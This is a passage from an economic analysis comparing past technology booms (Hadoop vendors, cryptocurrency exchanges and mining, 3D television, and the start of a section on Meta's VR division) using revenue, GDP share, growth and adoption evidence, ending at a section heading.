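The vendors' accounts can't show whether customers gained anything. Prasanna Tambe, then at New York University, tried to measure this in a 2014 study. Because Hadoop was free and ran on cheap hardware, a firm's spending was a poor guide to how much it used the software. Tambe instead measured each firm's investment in Hadoop by how many of its employees listed Hadoop skills on LinkedIn, which had over 175 million users at the time.

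Tambe found that between 2006 and 2011, investment in Hadoop was associated with 3% faster productivity growth in firms that already had a lot of data and were in regions where other firms were also investing in Hadoop. For other firms, Tambe found no statistically significant return. Over 30% of workers with Hadoop skills were in Silicon Valley, which had 4% of American IT jobs. Location made no difference for older databases, whose skills were easy to find anywhere.

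Tambe also describes the 3% more precisely as an output elasticity of about 0.03, which means that doubling a firm's Hadoop investment raises its output by about 2% if its other inputs stay the same. The figure can easily be misread as three extra percentage points of growth a year, which would be a larger effect.

Well-managed firms may also adopt new tools sooner and be more productive regardless of the tools. The conditions count somewhat against that explanation, since good management should raise productivity outside Silicon Valley too, but firms there differ from others in many ways. The study also ends before most of the vendors' revenue arrived. Early adopters with plenty of data probably had the most to gain, and the later buyers whose projects never entered production gained much less. Müller, Fay and vom Brocke still described reliable evidence on the value of big data as scarce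 in *The Effect of Big Data and Analytics on Firm Performance*, a later study of 814 companies.

### A vendor's revenue and the demand for what it does

A vendor's revenue is the total that customers spend on a function, here storing and analysing very large data sets, times the vendor's share of that spending:

$$R = D \times s$$

If total spending grows from $1 billion to $4 billion while a vendor's share falls from 80% to 20%, the vendor's revenue is $800 million in both years. Someone who looked only at the vendor's revenue would conclude that demand was flat, when it had quadrupled.

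Hadoop vendors lost customers to newer competitors. In the quarter to January 2021, the last of Cloudera's final full financial year as a public company, Cloudera had revenue of $226.6 million and Snowflake $190.5 million. A year later, Snowflake (2022) reported quarterly revenue of $383.8 million, well above that Cloudera figure. Databricks was also taking customers from the Hadoop vendors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold similar services.

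These successors' revenue overstates how much Hadoop's own function grew. Some customers of Snowflake, which sells a data warehouse, were replacing older warehouses and had never used Hadoop. Defining the function too broadly also overstates its success. Demand for "processing data" has risen for as long as there have been computers, and a forecaster who defined every case that loosely would find almost no failed booms. A fair test is whether the same buyers moved the same jobs to the new product. Many Hadoop customers did, so its function was a stronger success than that of expert systems, whose rules ended up inside ordinary software.

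Whether the vendors' early revenue was a good guide depends on what someone used it to predict in 2014. Intel invested in one vendor and had lost about half its money on paper by the time the company listed. A prediction that Hadoop would become the standard way to analyse company data would also have been wrong. But someone who predicted that companies would spend much more on analysing large data sets was right, and the early revenue was reasonable evidence for that. Hadoop was one improvement in computing, which was already a general-purpose technology, rather than a general-purpose technology itself. Tambe's results suggest that its direct benefits reached a fairly narrow group of firms.

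### The five measures

1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Cloudera's recognised revenue of $869 million in the year to January 2021, the highest it published before it went private. Forrester's estimate for all Hadoop software and services in 2017 was $800 million.
2. **Share of GDP.** About 0.004% of American GDP, and somewhat less in practice, because roughly a third of Cloudera's sales were abroad.
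3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** About 11% a year, from the two companies' combined $634 million in 2017. At the height of the boom it was much faster: Cloudera's revenue grew by about 51% a year between 2014 and 2017.
4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Large companies and public bodies paid for software they were using or trying out. Shareholders covered the losses, which at Cloudera came to about $1.6 billion on $3.1 billion of revenue from 2014 to 2020, though much of that was share-based pay and not cash.
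5. **What remained ten years later.** This entry is provisional, since the ten years run to 2031. Cloudera was still in business in February 2026, when Cloudera (2026) claimed growth of over 50% in "new and expansion business", a measure that leaves out renewals. Most of the growth in large-scale data analysis had gone to cloud services.

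## Cryptocurrency exchanges and mining in 2017 and 2021

Cryptocurrency businesses lost revenue in 2018 and again in 2022 because cryptocurrency prices fell, whereas Hadoop's vendors lost revenue because customers found better ways to do the same work. Cryptocurrency prices recovered both times, and much of the revenue came back with them.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can hold and send without a bank, because many computers keep a shared record of who owns what. Bitcoin is the oldest and largest. Exchanges earn money when people buy and sell tokens, and miners earn it by running the computers that maintain the record.

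### What an exchange earns

An exchange charges a percentage of each trade. If *f* is the fee rate, *N* the number of coins that customers trade and *p* the price of a coin, its trading revenue is

$$R = f \times N \times p$$

An exchange that charges 1% and whose customers trade 10,000 coins a day at $100 each earns $10,000 a day. If the price doubles, it earns $20,000 from the same number of coins. But a rising price also attracts customers, and if the number of coins traded doubles too, the exchange earns $40,000. The same thing happens in reverse when the price falls.

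The fee rate depends heavily on who is trading. Customers traded $295 billion on Coinbase, the largest American exchange, in the third quarter of 2025, according to FXStreet (2025). Institutions such as investment funds accounted for $236 billion of that but paid only $135 million in fees. Coinbase's transaction revenue that quarter was about $1.05 billion, judging by the comparison with the next quarter in *Coinbase Q4 2025 Revenue Misses Expectations Amid Losses* (Miller, 2026). Most of the remaining $900 million or so must have come from individuals, who traded $59 billion. They therefore paid roughly 1.5%, while institutions paid less than 0.06%, so an exchange like this needs small investors to keep trading.

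### What miners earn

Miners collect pending payments into batches called blocks. To add a block to the record, a miner's computer has to find a number that solves a puzzle, which it can do only by guessing. The first miner to succeed receives some new bitcoin, called the block reward, and any fees that the people making the payments have offered. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, however many machines are guessing. With a block reward of *B* and daily fees of *F*, all the miners together earn

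$$R = 144 \times B \times p + F$$

In 2021 the reward for mining a block was 6.25 bitcoin, and about 144 blocks were mined a day. At a price of $60,000 per bitcoin, miners earned about $54 million a day, not counting transaction fees.

The reward halves roughly every four years, so the price has to double for miners to earn the same amount. The table applies the formula at several high and low points, leaving out fees.

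| Date | Approximate price | Block reward | New bitcoin a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | $250 | 25 | 3,600 | $0.9 million |
| December 2017 | $19,000 | 12.5 | 1,800 | $34 million |
| Early 2019 | $3,500 | 12.5 | 1,800 | $6 million |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | 6.25 | 900 | $62 million |
| October 2022 | $20,000 | 6.25 | 900 | $18 million |
| October 2025 | $125,000 | 3.125 | 450 | $56 million |

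The prices for 2017 and 2019 come from Verdict. Those for 2015, 2021 and 2022 come from *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Miners' income fell by about 80% after the 2017 peak and about 70% after the 2021 peak. It recovered both times, although miners were producing fewer coins.

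### Bitmain and the market for mining machines

Bitmain, a Chinese company, sold most of the specialised computers that miners used. Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* puts Bitmain's 2017 market share at 74.5%. The company had to publish its accounts when it applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in September 2018.

| Period | Revenue ($m) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 137 |
| 2016 | 278 |
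| 2017 | 2,518 |
| First quarter of 2018 | about 1,850 |
| Second quarter of 2018 | about 990 |
| Third quarter of 2018 | perhaps 200 |

The 2016 and 2017 figures, and the total for the first half of 2018, come from CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO* (2018). Euromoney gives the 2015 figure and estimates that second-quarter revenue was $860 million lower than first-quarter revenue. The third-quarter figure is the least certain because it relies on an unnamed source, who told CoinDesk (2019) that revenue for the first nine months was slightly over $3 billion.

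The prospectus correctly reported that revenue in the first half of 2018 was up 937% on a year earlier, but revenue had already nearly halved between the first and second quarters. Multiplying first-quarter revenue by four gave an annual figure of $7.4 billion, while the same calculation for the third quarter gave less than $1 billion.

Bitmain's revenue fell faster than its customers' income because miners can stop buying machines when the price of bitcoin drops and keep running the ones they have. Mining equipment made up 94.3% of Bitmain's income in the first half of 2018, according to TechNode (2018), so the company had little else to sell. By the autumn, shops in Shenzhen were selling mining chips for a tenth of what they had charged the previous December.

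Bitmain had also accepted cryptocurrency as payment and kept much of it. Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018) reports that coins made up 28% of the company's assets in June. In the first half of the year, Bitmain wrote down those coins by $103 million and its unsold inventory by $253 million.

CoinDesk calculated that Bitmain lost about $500 million in the third quarter, and SiliconANGLE's *Bitmain booked a $500M quarterly loss as bitcoin price dropped* (2019) repeated the figure. It is probably too high, because CoinDesk subtracted a first-half profit of $1 billion from a nine-month profit of $500 million, and the $1 billion was gross profit, which is measured before overheads and tax. Net profit for the first half was $743 million. If the nine-month figure was also net profit, the loss was closer to $240 million. Either way, investors had lost their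 enthusiasm. Bitmain let its application expire in March 2019, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019).

### How closely revenue followed the price

Coinbase's annual revenue rose from about $0.5 billion in 2019 to $7.8 billion in 2021. It fell to $3.2 billion in 2022 and $3.1 billion in 2023, then recovered to $6.6 billion in 2024 and about $7.2 billion in 2025, when bitcoin reached a new record. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.215 billion, down 35% from $1.868 billion a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Coinbase Global, Inc. Profit Advances In Q3* (2026).

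An exchange's revenue may not closely follow coin prices over a single quarter. Bitcoin rose by more than 40% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for three quarters, according to Capital's *Coinbase revine pe plus după trei trimestre consecutive de pierderi* (2026), a Romanian business report. But Coinbase's revenue was about the same as in the previous quarter, and The Block's *Coinbase Q3 net income jumps 66% as prediction markets gain traction* (2026) reports that the value of trades in the coins themselves fell by 8%.

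Profit followed the price much more directly. Coinbase made $719 million in the quarter, but that included a $715 million gain on coins it owned. Its own adjusted figure for net income was $78 million (Coinbase, 2026).

The BIS study by Auer and colleagues, which tracked more than 200 exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022, helps explain why small investors come and go. Across countries and months, a 1% higher bitcoin price was associated with about 1.1% more daily users, or 0.9% more after controlling for share prices, gold, inflation and economic uncertainty. New users tended to arrive about two months after a price rise, which may be one reason Coinbase's trading hadn't picked up by the end of September 2026.

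New customers could also be pushing up the price, so Auer and colleagues looked for price changes that had another cause. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, bitcoin fell by 39%, and in the following days the inflow of new users in other countries slowed by 30%. When unrest in Kazakhstan disrupted mining in January 2022, the price fell by 19% and the inflow elsewhere slowed by 15%. These tests aren't perfect, since news of a Chinese crackdown might put off an investor in Brazil even if the price stayed the same. In a separate statistical model, higher prices brought in users, and an unexpected increase in users raised the price. Revenue can grow quickly this way without anyone finding a new use for the coins.

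### Who lost money

Auer and colleagues couldn't see what individual users had bought, so they simulated their purchases. About 73% of users had downloaded their first app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022, so anyone in this group who bought bitcoin the day they downloaded the app and kept it would have lost money. If users had instead bought $100 of bitcoin every month from the first download, 81% would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

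These estimates depend heavily on the date. Bitcoin later passed $100,000, so every simulated buyer who held on would have gained. Real users who sold in 2022 did worse, and the simulations can't show how many users sold then.

The study also found that when the price rose, the smallest holders tended to add coins while the largest sold. It concludes that large holders made money at small users' expense, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on downloads. Price and the other variables explained less than 1% of the daily changes in holdings, and a very large holding may belong to an exchange holding coins for thousands of customers.

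### Bitcoin as money in El Salvador

If people used bitcoin to pay for things, exchange revenue might be an early sign of a better payment system. Until 2021, its supporters could argue that people didn't spend bitcoin because shops didn't accept it, which in turn gave shops no reason to accept it. In September 2021, El Salvador tried to solve this problem by making bitcoin legal tender and requiring every business to accept it.

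El Salvador's government launched an app called Chivo Wallet that let people hold bitcoin or dollars and exchange them without a fee. It gave each citizen who downloaded the app $30 in bitcoin, nearly four days' pay for a farm worker on the minimum wage. Drivers who paid with the app got cheaper petrol.

*Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten, 2022) reports an in-person survey of 1,800 households conducted five months later. Just over half of adults had tried to download the app, mostly to get the $30 bonus. About 20% of adults kept using it after spending the bonus, mainly to move dollars. Even among these users, the median person sent no bitcoin payments in a typical month. Downloads had almost stopped by the start of 2022.

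Businesses used bitcoin little more than households did. About 20% accepted it, even though the law required it, and 11% had made any sales in it. Bitcoin accounted for 4.9% of sales, and 88% of the businesses that received it converted it into dollars. These figures come from the business owners and employees in the household sample, so they are rougher than the results for households. However, two business surveys also found that only 10 to 14% of firms had sold anything for bitcoin.

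The government had hoped to help people without bank accounts, who were about 70% of the sample. But the people most likely to try the app were young, educated men who already had bank accounts. When Alvarez and colleagues asked how much users would pay to convert bitcoin into dollars, the median answer was five cents. They concluded that people wouldn't use the app without the subsidies.

El Salvador's experiment was partly a test of a government app, Chivo, rather than of bitcoin alone. People who avoided the app mostly said that they preferred cash or didn't trust the system, and Chivo required them to identify themselves. People were also more likely to adopt it if their friends had, so a longer campaign might have built momentum. But few countries are likely to offer bitcoin better conditions, and in 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept it.

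American evidence covers a longer period. *Banking* (2026), a chapter of the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, reports how adults said they used cryptocurrency in the previous year.

| Use | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Bought something or made a payment | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sent money to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

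Investment in cryptocurrency fell after the 2021 boom and partly recovered, while its use for payments hardly changed. If the 2021 revenue had been an early sign of demand for a new kind of money, more people should have been spending cryptocurrency four years later.

### Why trading revenue says little about productivity

An exchange can earn revenue from trades that don't produce anything. Suppose Ana sells a bitcoin to Ben for $60,000 and buys it back a year later for $20,000. Before fees, Ana has gained $40,000 and Ben has lost the same amount. If the exchange charges the buyer 1% each time, it earns $800 from $80,000 of trading. Ana owns the same coin as before, and she and Ben together are $800 poorer.

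Trading in shares can also be a transfer between traders, but a stock market helps companies raise money, and share prices give investors some guidance on which companies deserve it. Auer and colleagues describe the cryptocurrency system as largely self-referential, with no role in financing investment in the real economy. Traders may still get something for their fees, such as the enjoyment of a gamble or a way to diversify their savings, but those benefits count as consumption and don't make other industries more productive.

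Mining transfers value from existing bitcoin owners to miners, because new coins slightly dilute existing holdings. But it is only partly a transfer, since miners spend much of that value on electricity and machines, which could have produced something else.

Better mining machines don't produce more bitcoin either. If every miner buys a chip that guesses twice as fast, the software makes the puzzle twice as hard, and miners still find 144 blocks a day. The extra computing only makes the record harder to attack. The productivity gain in Hulten's formula is therefore close to zero, however large the industry's sales.

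### Stablecoins and tokenised assets

Supporters of cryptocurrency have a better case in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money at a fixed rate, usually one dollar. The issuer backs them with dollars or safe debt. Tokenised assets are similar records of ownership for conventional investments, such as government bonds. Both use the technology behind cryptocurrencies without the unstable price.

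Stablecoins could plausibly make payments cheaper. A transfer abroad often passes through several banks, and each may add a fee or a delay. If a worker sending $200 home paid a fee of $2 instead of $12, the family would gain $10 from every transfer without any trader losing money. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair, who were recommending Coinbase's shares, told clients that stablecoins will revolutionise cross-border payments, according to The Block.

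Stablecoins have also kept growing through the latest fall in trading. In the third quarter of 2026, customers held an average of $22 billion of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in Coinbase's products, 49% more than a year before. Coinbase earned $328 million from stablecoins that quarter, or 27% of its revenue.

However, this revenue comes mostly from interest on the reserves. Coinbase says it holds roughly 30% of all USDC, which implies that about $73 billion was in circulation. It also reports that it received about half of the income from the coin over the past year. Doubling its quarterly revenue from USDC to estimate the total, then multiplying by four, gives about $2.6 billion a year. That is 3.6% of $73 billion, which looks like the return on short-term government debt. Coinbase would earn its share even if nobody spent the coins, and would lose half of it if interest rates halved.

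Transfer volumes are a more direct measure of use, but they include many transfers that aren't payments. A trading program that sends the same $1 million back and forth 500 times a day adds $500 million to the daily volume without paying for anything. Exchanges also move stablecoins between their own accounts, and traders use them as cash while buying and selling other cryptocurrencies. Any estimate of payments has to exclude these transfers, which is hard partly because a program's address looks much like a person's.

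The El Salvador survey gives mixed support for the usefulness of stablecoins. Active users of Chivo sent four times as many payments in dollars as in bitcoin, so a digital dollar was more useful to them. But fewer than 10% of respondents gave bitcoin's unstable price as their main reason for not using it, and a stable price is a stablecoin's main advantage over bitcoin. An ordinary payment app can also move dollars without a blockchain. Stablecoins will probably do best where such apps don't work, especially across borders.

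Regulation has become more favourable. The European Union's rules for stablecoin issuers took effect in 2024. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which lets approved companies issue stablecoins if they hold safe reserves of equal value, and bars them from paying interest to holders. Clear rules may persuade banks and large firms to use stablecoins, but it is too early to tell.

Coinbase is also expanding into businesses closer to its old one. Its prediction markets, where customers bet on future events, had a run rate of more than $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's. Most of the money in those markets also passes from losing traders to winning ones.

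Cryptocurrency has survived two crashes and may well become a lasting industry. So far it isn't a general-purpose technology, because few businesses outside finance use it to produce anything. Stablecoins are the part most likely to change that.

### The five measures

1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Coinbase's recognised revenue was $7.8 billion in 2021. Miners produced about 330,000 bitcoin that year, worth roughly $15 billion at an average price in the high $40,000s. Bitmain's revenue in the earlier boom was $2.5 billion in 2017 and $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018.
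2. **Share of GDP.** About 0.03% of American GDP for Coinbase. Mining took place in many countries, and its revenue was about 0.015% of world GDP.
3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** Coinbase's revenue grew almost fifteenfold in the last two of those years, from 2019 to 2021. Bitmain's grew eighteenfold between 2015 and 2017.
4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Individuals paid most of the trading fees, largely out of savings they hoped to increase. Existing holders paid miners through dilution, and miners bought machines with coins they had earned or expected to earn. Very few of these buyers were paying for something that made their own work more productive.
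5. **What remained ten years later.** This entry is provisional, since the ten years run to 2027 for the first boom and 2031 for the second. In the third quarter of 2026 Coinbase was still earning revenue at about 60% of its 2021 rate, and almost half of its net revenue came from subscriptions and services, including stablecoins. In 2025 about 2% of American adults had used cryptocurrency to make a payment, the same share as in 2021.

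## 3D television from 2010 to 2017

Manufacturers shipped about 113 million 3D televisions between 2010 and 2013, but many buyers only wanted a good television. By 2017 every large manufacturer had dropped 3D, largely because owners hardly used it.

A person's eyes are about six centimetres apart, so each sees a slightly different picture, and the brain uses the differences to judge depth. A 3D television imitates this by showing two pictures, and glasses let each eye see only one of them. With active-shutter glasses, the screen switches rapidly between the left and right pictures, and the lenses go dark in turn to match. These glasses were heavy and expensive, needed recharging, and often didn't work with another brand's television. With polarised glasses, the screen shows both pictures at once on alternate rows, and each lens blocks the rows meant for the other eye. These glasses were light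 and cheap and had no batteries, but each eye saw only half the rows. With either type, anyone watching without glasses saw a blurred double image.

### *Avatar* and the living room

Manufacturers were already showing 3D televisions at a Berlin trade fair in September 2009, three months before the release of James Cameron's film *Avatar*, but the film made executives much more confident about the business. MPR News' *Who's watching?* (2012) reports that *Avatar* took $2.8 billion at the box office and that television executives expected it to sell 3D sets and subscriptions to 3D channels. Nine such channels followed. The sports network ESPN predicted a "3-D tsunami", according to the Associated Press's *3-D TV falls flat* (2013).

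3D was popular in cinemas, where audiences spent $7.0 billion on 3D films worldwide in 2011, according to Advanced Television's *Analyst: Global 3D market flourishes*. But this was a poor guide to whether people would want 3D at home, because cinema audiences sit facing the screen for two hours, while people at home often watch television as they cook, talk or look at their phones.

### Sales that beat the forecasts

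The market research firm DisplaySearch counted worldwide shipments and made the forecasts in the table. Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013) reported its shipment figures for the first three years, and Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014) reported those for 2013. The forecast for 2011 appeared in Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011), and the rest appeared in Digital TV News' *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast* (2010).

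| Year | 3D sets shipped | Share of flat TVs | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.26 million | – | 2.5 million (April 2010) |
| 2011 | 24.14 million | 11% | 18 million (January 2011) |
| 2012 | 41.45 million | 19% | – |
| 2013 | 44.97 million | 20.6% | 27 million (April 2010) |

In July 2010 DisplaySearch expected shipments of 42.9 million 3D televisions in 2014, according to Digital TV News' *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010* (2010). Manufacturers passed that number a year early, so by that forecast the boom looked ahead of schedule. By January 2011 DisplaySearch had raised its 2014 forecast to 91 million. In October 2012 it predicted about 180 million sets for 2019, Satellite Markets' *TV to Drive Global Demand for 3D-Ready Devices* (2012) reports. But shipments grew by only about 8% in 2013, and in 2019 no large manufacturer was making 3D televisions. DisplaySearch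 had some warning, since it said in the 2012 announcement that owners hadn't watched much in 3D.

### What the shipment figures counted

DisplaySearch counted every television that could show 3D, regardless of why people bought it. Manufacturers added 3D to their better sets first. Shutter glasses need a screen that changes its picture very quickly, and expensive televisions already had one, so adding 3D cost relatively little. DisplaySearch expected 30% of the faster LCD televisions to have 3D in 2011, according to TV Technology's *Sales of 3DTV Sets Expected to Reach 100M Worldwide by 2014*. Competition was also making 3D a compulsory feature, DisplaySearch said that January, so someone who wanted a large, sharp screen might have had trouble avoiding it.

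Surveys suggest few people were looking for 3D. In 2010, 83% of Americans surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte said 3D wouldn't persuade them to buy a television, and 60% of flat-screen owners said they wouldn't pay anything extra for it, according to TV Technology's *3D Doesn’t Compel TV Purchase for 83 Percent of Americans*. The Conversation cites a 2012 survey by Australia's media regulator in which 16% gave 3D as a key reason for buying a television, compared with 78% for high definition.

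Crediting the whole price of a television to 3D therefore greatly overstates what people spent on 3D. Suppose a manufacturer sells *N* sets with a new feature, that a set without it would cost *P*, and that the feature adds *m* to the price. If *n* of the buyers wouldn't have bought a set without the feature, then

$$\text{reported revenue} = N(P+m) \qquad \text{revenue due to the feature} = nP + Nm$$

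If the manufacturer charges $1,020 for a set with 3D instead of $1,000 for one without it, and sells 1,000 of them, its reported revenue from 3D televisions is $1,020,000. If 50 of the buyers would not have bought a set without 3D, the feature brought in only $70,000 of that revenue, from 50 extra sales at $1,000 and 1,000 surcharges of $20.

Total television sales give no sign that 3D attracted many extra buyers. DisplaySearch counted 248 million televisions shipped in 2010. Figures from another firm, Futuresource, cited in Advanced Television's *4K TV set shipments up 700%* (2014), imply about 227 million in 2013. The two firms may count differently, and many households had only recently bought their first flat screen, but 3D sets seem mostly to have sold in place of ordinary ones. The same problem arises whenever a company adds a feature to something people already buy, such as AI in office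 software.

### How many owners watched in 3D

An analyst at the research firm NPD said in 2012 that the real measure of 3D television's success was whether owners put on the glasses, CDRinfo reported. Two broadcasters provide the best evidence of whether they did.

The BBC trialled several programmes in 3D when about 1.5 million British households had a 3D television. Around half of them watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, according to Advanced Television's *BBC puts 3D on hold* (2013). Fewer than 5%, or 75,000 households, watched the Queen's Christmas speech or the children's drama *Mr. Stink* in 3D. The BBC's head of 3D called watching it at home "quite a hassly experience", and the BBC suspended its 3D programmes in 2013.

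ESPN's 3D channel opened in June 2010 and showed about 140 live events a year. Cable and satellite companies offered it to some 75 million American households, though few subscribed, according to Next TV's *ESPN Shutting Down 3D Channel at Year's End*. Nielsen, which measures American television ratings, did not report the channel's audience because it was too small. ESPN announced in June 2013 that it would close the channel and described the number of viewers as "extremely limited and not growing".

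Some surveys found much more viewing. In January 2013 the Consumer Electronics Association, which represents manufacturers, said 42% of 3D television owners watched at least five hours of 3D a week and 21% of American homes had one, according to ETCentric's *CEA Study Indicates U.S. Adoption of 3D TV on the Rise* (2013).

The association's sales figures make this hard to believe. MarketingProfs reports that consumers bought 1.1 million 3D sets in 2010 and 5.6 million in 2012, and the association's market shares imply roughly 2.5 million for 2011. The total is about 9 million sets, but 21% of American homes is about 25 million. Many of the people in the study had probably never owned a 3D television, so their accounts of watching one are weak evidence.

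The research firm IHS found 3D televisions in 9% of American homes, which fits the sales figures much better. In its survey, 22% of owners had never used the 3D function, according to Information Display's *Fewer U.S. Consumers Interested in Buying New TVs*. The rest may have used it only once or twice. StreamTV Insider reported that 60% of the 3,065 owners in an industry group's 2011 survey used their sets for 3D. HDTV Magazine's *DEG Cranks Up The 3D Hype Machine* (2011) pointed out that the survey didn't ask how often they wore the glasses.

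Manufacturers eventually gave up on 3D, as broadcasters had. CNET's *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead* (2017) reports that Vizio stopped offering 3D in 2013 and Samsung in 2016, and that LG and Sony left it out of their 2017 models. LG said its research showed that 3D was not a top consideration for buyers, and cited anecdotal evidence of low use. In the United States, 3D sets fell from 23% of spending on televisions in 2012 to 8% in 2016.

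### Why they didn't watch

The usual explanations are the glasses, physical discomfort, a shortage of programmes, and how little 3D added to ordinary television.

Viewers may have objected to wearing any glasses at all. Deloitte and Nielsen both found that people disliked the glasses because they got in the way of other activities, such as reading or using a computer. Price and weight can't have been the main problem, because cheap polarised glasses were available from the end of 2010 and sets that used them soon had a large share of the market. LG sold these sets and still gave up on 3D, only a year after Samsung, which used shutter glasses.

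Discomfort put off a substantial minority of viewers. A viewer's eyes turn towards a point in front of or behind the screen but must focus on the screen itself, which can be tiring. In the 2011 industry survey, 26% of respondents couldn't use the glasses or had trouble adapting to them. The other three quarters or so could watch comfortably enough, but most of them seem to have watched very little.

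3D programmes were scarce at first, with only 40 titles available on Blu-ray at the end of 2010. In an NPD survey of 332 owners the following spring, 40% were satisfied with the amount of 3D programming and 47% with having to wear glasses, according to TV Technology's *3-D movies top list of 3-D TV viewing experiences, says NPD study*. But viewing stayed low after the supply improved. ESPN produced 380 events in three years without building an audience.

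The BBC's results fit the last explanation best. The households had the same glasses and televisions in July and December, and the BBC supplied the programmes both times. About half put the glasses on for a spectacular ceremony, but hardly any did for a speech. The ceremony was also far more popular in any format, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, it seems that people would accept the small nuisance of wearing glasses for an occasional event, but that 3D improved everyday programmes too little to justify wearing them. Manufacturers next promoted ultra-high definition, which needed no glasses.

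### Broadcasters and viewers waiting for each other

Few people would buy a television for its 3D without 3D programmes to watch, and broadcasters had little reason to make those programmes for the few people who had sets. DisplaySearch said in January 2011 that manufacturers expected selling the sets first to encourage programme makers to follow. When the BBC stopped making 3D programmes, it planned to wait and see whether more people bought sets, according to The Register's *BBC abandons 3D TV, cites 'disappointing' results* (2013).

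More viewers might not have helped broadcasters much, though. Filming in 3D required pairs of cameras on special mounts. Quick cuts in 3D made viewers dizzy, so operators held their shots for longer. As a result, a network usually needed a second crew for the ordinary broadcast. A Sony executive told the Associated Press that 3D divided a broadcaster's audience share instead of increasing it.

Suppose a match costs $200,000 to film and attracts a million viewers, each worth $1 in advertising. The network makes $800,000. If it spends another $200,000 on a 3D version and only existing viewers watch it, the profit falls to $600,000, no matter how many of them switch. The network gains only if 3D attracts new viewers or if people pay extra for it. If 100,000 existing viewers switched, each would have to pay $2 to cover the added cost.

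The deadlock also can't explain why people who had both a 3D set and programmes to watch on it didn't watch them. Bundling had put 3D televisions into millions of homes, and broadcasters spent three years paying for programmes that lost money. If the only problem had been each side waiting for the other, viewing should have grown as both invested.

### A feature for households

3D television is weak evidence about technologies that businesses use to produce things, because nobody expected it to raise productivity. Households bought the sets, and any benefit would have been enjoyment, which productivity statistics leave out. Even if every family had watched in 3D each evening, it would have been a successful consumer product rather than a general-purpose technology. Forecasters who count it as a failed general-purpose technology lower the base rate of success by including a product that could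 never have become one.

Businesses also have more reason than households to check whether they use what they buy. A company that pays for software every year can cancel it, and Hadoop's vendors lost revenue when customers did. A household pays for a television once, so the manufacturer keeps the money even if nobody uses the 3D glasses. That allowed 3D shipments to keep rising in 2013 while broadcasters were closing their 3D channels. ETNews' *Samsung and LG Greatly Reduce Their 3D TV Businesses* suggested that 3D displays might yet find uses in medicine, education and construction design. Those uses could raise productivity, but they had little to do with why people bought 3D televisions.

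### The five measures

The value of 3D set sales can only be estimated. The average television cost $652 in 2013, according to Futuresource, so 45 million sets at that price would be worth $29 billion. But 3D sets cost more than average. In the United States in 2012, they made up 18% of televisions sold and 23% of sales by value, which suggests a price about 28% above average and a total of about $37 billion.

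1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Shipments of 45 million sets in 2013, worth roughly $30 to $37 billion at retail prices. Revenue due to the 3D feature was much smaller. If it added $50 to the price of each set, which is only an assumption, and attracted no extra buyers, it brought in about $2.2 billion.
2. **Share of GDP.** About 0.04 to 0.05% of world GDP for the whole price of the sets, and about 0.003% for the assumed $50.
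3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** Shipments grew twentyfold between 2010 and 2013, or about 170% a year, but by only 8% in the last of those years.
4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Households paid out of their own income, mostly for a television they would have bought anyway. Broadcasters and manufacturers paid for most of the 3D programmes and earned little from them.
5. **What remained ten years later.** Very little in the home. The large manufacturers had all dropped 3D by 2017 and hadn't brought it back by 2023. People with older sets or home projectors could still watch 3D discs, and cinemas were still showing 3D films.

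## Virtual-reality headsets and Meta's Reality Labs

In March 2014 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a start-up that made virtual-reality (VR) headsets but had not yet released one for consumers. From the start of 2019 to September 2026, Meta's headset and glasses division, Reality Labs, had revenue of $13.6 billion and cost about $114 billion to run.

A VR headset shows each eye a slightly different picture, as a 3D television does, but it also tracks the wearer's head and redraws the pictures many times a second, so wearers who look left see the left side of the virtual room. Mixed-reality headsets add cameras, so the wearer can see the real room with computer images placed in it. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses, and most people use them for purposes other than virtual or mixed reality, such as taking photos, listening to music or talking to an AI assistant.

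### From Oculus to the metaverse

Three well-known headsets went on sale in 2016. The Oculus Rift cost $599 and the HTC Vive $799, and both needed a powerful computer. Sony's headset cost $399 and needed a PlayStation. Facebook later put the computer inside the headset, and in October 2020, during the pandemic, it released the Quest 2 for $299.

The Quest 2 sold well, and Reality Labs' revenue roughly doubled in 2020 and again in 2021. Late in 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and dropped the Oculus brand, as Francis (2022) reported. The new name referred to the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would meet, work and play. Meta's main app for it was Horizon Worlds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, claimed that the metaverse could be worth trillions of dollars by 2030. A report that Meta commissioned in 2023 said the metaverse could add $760 billion to American GDP by 2035,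 according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

### What Reality Labs earned and lost

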